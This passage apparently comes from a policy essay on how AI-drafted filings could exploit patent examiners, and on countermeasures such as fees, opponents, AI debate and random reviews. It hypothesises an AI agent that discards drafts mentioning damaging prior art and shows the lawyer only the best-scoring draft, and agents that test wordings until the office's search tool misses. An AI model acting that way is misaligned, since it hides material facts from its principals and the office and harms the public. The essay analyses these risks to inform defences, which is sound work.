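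Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50 percent more time for one year's secondary drug applications would bring generic versions to market a combined 16.9 years sooner across all the drugs affected. The savings in litigation alone would cover the cost. But companies that expect to lose their monopolies sooner may develop fewer new drugs, and Frakes and Wasserman say the overall benefit depends on how large that drop is.

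A filer could respond to longer examinations by using up the extra time. An AI agent can easily add claims, technical detail and arguments that the examiner has to read. Extra time also helps only if the examiner searches in the right place. With twice as long, the examiner of the infusion-pump valve might search hospital equipment twice as thoroughly without ever looking at dairies. Filers also push harder when more is at stake. Examiners already have extra time for patents on approved drugs, according to *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022), yet the owners of those applications are more likely than others to contest a rejection instead of amending their claims.

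In October 2019, the USPTO began giving more time to the examiners who had the least. But in October 2025, it raised the output it expects of examiners from 95 to 100 percent of their production goal (Datta and Shinbashi 2026). An examiner who had been just meeting the old requirement now has 5 percent less time per application, or about one hour less out of 20. *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* (Robertson 2025) reports that some examiners expected quality to slip. The pressure to raise output comes from a backlog of unexamined applications, which peaked at more than 830,000 and was 788,000 at the end of fiscal year 2025 (USPTO, *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Submission*, 2026).

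### Fewer tries

The US patent office can never finally reject an application, because a refused applicant can always file again. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents*, proposed limiting repeat applications, which then made up more than 40 percent of the backlog. They had found that the office grants more patents when it is short of money and has a backlog, so persistent applicants may benefit both from their extra attempts and from the backlog those attempts add to.

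In the hypothetical office from the theory section, examiners wrongly refuse 30 sound applications on the first try. A second try corrects about 28 of those refusals and adds 64 false grants. A third corrects one or two more and adds another 51 false grants. Real offices will differ, but later tries will usually help unsound applications more than sound ones because most sound ones have already succeeded.

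In 2007 the USPTO issued rules that would have required applicants to justify more than two continuations or more than one extra round of examination. A federal court blocked the rules the day before they were due to take effect, and the office withdrew them in 2009. It has since relied on fees to limit these requests.

In January 2025 the USPTO introduced a charge for late continuations, set out in its *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). A continuation filed more than six years after the first application in its family costs an extra $2,700, and one filed after more than nine years costs an extra $4,000, with discounts for small companies. The charge is mainly meant to recover costs. The office spends about $6,165 examining an application, charges about $2,000 for it, and makes up the difference from renewal fees, but late continuations expire before all of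 those fees come due. Based on past filing patterns, the charge would apply to about 6.5 percent of applications.

A filer can avoid the charge by filing earlier. In *Strategic Prosecution in 2026*, the law firm Sterne Kessler advises clients who expect a long campaign to do this. Once an AI agent can draft continuations cheaply, a company could file several speculative ones in year five, and the office would still lose more than $4,000 on each.

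The fees for extra rounds of examination on the same application rose too. The first request for continued examination went from $1,360 to $1,500, and each later one from $2,000 to $2,860. Juristat's *How Patent Prosecution Strategies and Behaviors Are Evolving Amidst a Changing USPTO* reports that by the end of 2025 these requests had fallen to the lowest level in its data, both in number and relative to office actions. This is the best evidence that fees change what applicants do, but it isn't conclusive, because the office also changed its rules on interviews and its guidance on software patents that year, and Juristat had no comparison group. The figures also don't show whether applicants gave up on unsound applications or sound ones. A fee discourages applicants whose patents are worth little to them, so it may not deter someone seeking a bad patent on a profitable drug.

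The third new fee applies to long lists of prior art. An applicant pays $200 for submitting more than 50 documents, $500 for more than 100 and $800 for more than 200. The USPTO expected the fee to affect about 13 percent of applications. It had been giving examiners about 80,000 extra hours a year, worth $10 million, to read such lists, some of which contain tens of thousands of documents. For a list of 10,000, the maximum fee comes to eight cents per document, which is too little to deter an applicant who wants to hide a relevant document among irrelevant ones. The count also restarts with every continuation.

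For less extreme lists, the fee may encourage applicants to remove irrelevant documents, and AI is well suited to that task. But whoever shortens the list also decides what the examiner sees. If an agent has learned which lists precede a grant and cuts 300 documents to 50, the dairy valve could be among the 250 it drops as marginal. In 2006 the office proposed requiring applicants to explain the relevance of each document when they submitted more than 20. This requirement would have made it harder to hide an important document in a long list, but the office never adopted it.

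### An opponent

An opponent has a reason to examine the parts of a filing that the filer would prefer nobody examined. AI researchers have studied a version of this adversarial scrutiny called debate, in which two advocates argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Its proponents hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one.

Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate between people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The debaters had read a long passage, but the judge saw only their arguments and the quotations they chose to reveal. Judges picked the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases. With a single adviser, whose role is much like a patent applicant's, about half of the judges' errors arose because the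 adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that human judges who followed a debate between language models answered 88 percent of questions correctly, compared with 60 percent for people who did not. Optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness made judges more accurate, whereas optimizing a single model for approval made them less accurate in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. A 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues used questions closer to real disputes, asking people to judge claims about COVID-19 and the climate. People were up to 10 percentage points more accurate with two AI advisers on opposite sides than with one.

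Other results are less encouraging. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short written arguments for competing answers didn't help people answer questions about a passage they had little time to read. In debates that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020, a dishonest debater could build an argument so long and intricate that the honest debater couldn't find the mistake in it, despite knowing there was one. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges in 2024, debate clearly helped on questions where the debaters had read something the judge hadn't, but gave mixed results on others.

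In the successful experiments, both debaters had read the passage containing the evidence that settled the question. With a patent application, the document that would defeat it may not be in the file. A dairy equipment maker would recognize the valve at once, but an AI opponent appointed by the patent office might search only hospital equipment, as the examiner did. An AI opponent therefore needs a different search from the examiner's as well as an instruction to disagree.

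Most patent examinations, drug approvals and reviews of company reports have no opposing party. Outsiders can send the US patent office prior art while an application is pending, but they take no further part. Court cases often go unopposed too. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that, where data existed, more than 70 percent of US debt collection lawsuits ended in a default judgment, usually because the person sued never responded. A filer looking for easy approvals would choose proceedings where no one is likely to object, or write more than the other side has the resources to answer.

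Opponents can challenge a patent after it is granted, but this has become harder. Frakes and Wasserman's figures imply that a challenge at the Patent Trial and Appeal Board costs about $450,000. The board can also decline to hear a challenge for reasons unrelated to the patent's validity. In 2025 the USPTO's director, John Squires, took personal control of those decisions, and Juristat reports that the refusal rate rose from about 35 percent to more than 57 percent within months. Squires later added other factors to consider, including whether the patent's owner manufactures in the United States.

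Challengers have turned to reexamination, in which they ask the patent office to look at a patent again. Requests rose from 20–55 a month in 2024 to around 100 a month at the end of 2025. Reexamination is a weaker substitute because the patent goes back to an examiner and the challenger mostly can't argue the case after making the request. A filer can also make challenges more expensive by getting many overlapping patents. A competitor facing ten of them might have to pay for ten challenges, and AI drafting makes it cheap for the filer to add more.

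### Unpredictability

A filer can't tailor a document to a particular adjudicator without knowing who it will be. Random assignment within an art unit already gives the patent office some protection, but an examiner who knows the subject will usually search better than one picked at random. The USPTO told senators that it planned to match each application automatically to the best-suited examiner starting in October 2020. Better matching should reduce honest mistakes, even if it also makes it easier for lawyers to tailor their drafting to the examiner.

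Second reviews can also be targeted or random. In 2000 the USPTO began having a second examiner review business-method applications that the first wanted to allow. John Allison and Starling Hunter argued in 2006 that a programme aimed at one class of technology is easy to avoid, because applicants can draft claims that fall into a different class. Drafting claims this way would not help applicants avoid a second review if applications were selected at random.

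The patent office grants about 365,000 patents a year. Fully re-examining a random tenth of them just before grant, at 20 hours each, would take 730,000 hours and cost about $63 million at the hourly rate in Frakes and Wasserman's estimate. If the second examiner caught half of the false grants, an unsound application that had passed the first examination would have a 5 percent chance of being caught. That is far below the 40 percent needed, in the earlier example of random inspection, to deter a filer whose only penalty would be losing the approval.

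Such a review would be more useful for measurement. Suppose 12 percent of the patents drafted by one tool are false grants, compared with 20 percent for another tool. Rechecking about 330 patents from each would usually detect the difference, provided the second examiners ran new searches and the office knew which tool drafted each patent. The office currently knows neither rate, and the internal reviewers described earlier often fail to find errors.

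A more drastic approach is to restrict the data that filers learn from. In March 2019 France made it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiles of judges could lead people to put pressure on them and to choose courts strategically.

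The ban also prevents useful scrutiny. A few years before it, the French lawyer Michaël Benesty used published decisions to show that some judges rejected appeals against deportation far more often than others. The American research on asylum judges and patent examiners relies on the same kind of comparison. Without such comparisons, a person with an unusually harsh judge may never find out, and neither may the public.

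France may get little protection from its ban. A large law firm can keep records of how judges treated its own cases, and a private model trained on those records would be hard to detect. The ban also concerns named individuals, but some of the best-documented weaknesses affect judges in general. For example, a filer can exploit the influence of irrelevant numbers without knowing who the judge is.

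Ebrahim (2019), in *Automation and Predictive Analytics in Patent Prosecution*, considers two options for the USPTO. It could limit access to records of past examinations, since these benefit whoever has the best software, or it could publish its own predictions for everyone. Publication would help small inventors catch up with large companies, but it would also make lenient examiners easier for every applicant to identify. If the office used the same predictions to correct those examiners, applicants would soon gain little from identifying them.

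### Liability

Courts and patent offices also rely on filers' duty to be honest. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its factual claims have support and its legal arguments are not frivolous. Professional rules also forbid false statements to a court and require lawyers to disclose binding authority against their position if the other side has missed it. When no opponent is present, lawyers must tell the judge all the important facts they know, including unfavourable ones.

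Patent applicants have a comparable duty to disclose material information. Under the USPTO's rules, information is material if it isn't repetitive and either would, on its face, make a claim unpatentable or contradicts something the applicant has argued. The courts are more lenient. Since *Therasense*, a 2011 appeal decision, they usually hold a patent unenforceable for nondisclosure only if the office would have refused a claim had it known the missing fact and the applicant specifically intended to deceive.

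These duties cover only what people know. A drafter who finds the dairy valve and leaves it out violates them, but one who deliberately avoids searching does not, because US applicants have no duty to search. The duties also don't forbid describing the valve only in hospital language.

An AI agent widens this gap. It might come across the dairy valve while testing drafts, discard the drafts that mention it because they score badly, and show the lawyer only the highest-scoring one. The duty of disclosure falls on the individuals involved in the application, who would not know about the valve. Requiring filers to keep an agent's searches and rejected drafts would at least create evidence for a later dispute. The requirement would also give companies a reason to use agents that search less, unless the office also required a search.

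Rules on disclosing the use of AI were written to address unchecked AI text, not filings optimized against adjudicators. In May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked what it wrote. Other judges adopted their own versions, but the federal appeals court covering Texas proposed a similar rule and decided against it in June 2024. Goodwin's *AI-to-AI Negotiation in Patent Prosecution* (2025) explains that the USPTO holds AI-assisted submissions to the same standards as any others and still requires a person to sign them.

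A certificate of this kind can prompt a lawyer to check for invented cases, but it doesn't show the judge whether the software tried one version or a thousand, or what it was trained to achieve. Disclosure would be more useful if it included the name of the drafting tool and the office combined it with random second reviews. The office could then compare false grants between tools and detect exploitation without having to prove intent.

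### AI on the adjudicator's side

AI could directly remove some of examiners' blind spots, because an examiner with a better search tool might find the dairy valve whatever words the application uses. In October 2025 the USPTO began a pilot in which software searches for prior art before the examiner starts work and sends the results to the applicant. Goodwin reports that the pilot was to run until April 2026 or until the office had accepted 1,600 applications, about 0.3 percent of a year's filings. Sterne Kessler expects such tools to find better and less familiar prior art and to reduce the differences between examiners.

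Early search results should help an honest applicant, who can narrow or abandon a claim before spending more money. A less scrupulous applicant can also use them to see what the office's software has missed. A company that learned the search had returned only hospital equipment would know its broad claim had a good chance. Over many applications, it could learn which wording produces the weakest searches.

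It may be hard to tell whether the pilot improves decisions. Applicants had to volunteer and pay a fee, so they may differ from those who stayed out. The Jotwell review had already criticized the office for not selecting pilot participants at random from the applicants who wanted to join. GAO also found that the office had generally not planned or assessed its quality initiatives effectively. The office is nevertheless extending its use of AI. In its budget request, it expects AI-supported examination to help reduce the backlog, so some of the time the software saves will probably go into deciding more applications.

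A shared search tool also gives every examiner the same blind spots, whereas now one examiner might think of dairies when another does not. Suppose that half of all examiners would miss the dairy valve, while the tool would miss it with only 10 percent of possible wordings. For ordinary applicants, the tool cuts the chance of a miss from 50 to 10 percent. An applicant who can test wordings against the same tool can raise that chance to 100 percent by choosing a wording that makes the tool miss the valve. With these invented figures, the office is still better off overall until about 44 percent of applicants learn to do this, but a growing share of the remaining errors will come from their applications.

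The office could reduce this danger by using several different search systems, changing them without notice, and letting examiners search on their own before they see the systems' results. Each measure takes time or reduces consistency. Letting an AI system make the decision would be riskier, since advocacy and the order of arguments can sway AI judges.

Ebrahim's larger proposal is a unit inside the USPTO that would use AI to counter applicants' AI. It would filter out meaningless machine-generated text, identify organizations that flood the office with nearly identical applications, and look for the same patterns that filers look for. If it found an examiner who granted unusually many patents, the office could reassign examiners before applicants took advantage. Ebrahim expects the examiners' union to resist this. The union would have some reason to, because a high grant rate may only mean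 that an examiner receives good applications.

The office's one advantage in such a contest is that it can see every applicant's filings, including unpublished and abandoned ones, while each company sees only its own and the public record. It could therefore notice that one firm's applications keep passing after unusually narrow searches, even if no single application looks suspicious. But Ebrahim expects private companies to have more money for AI than the office. A unit that learned only from past decisions would also treat every undetected false grant as a correct one. To learn what examiners miss, it would need applications that someone had searched far more thoroughly, which would again take up examiners' time.
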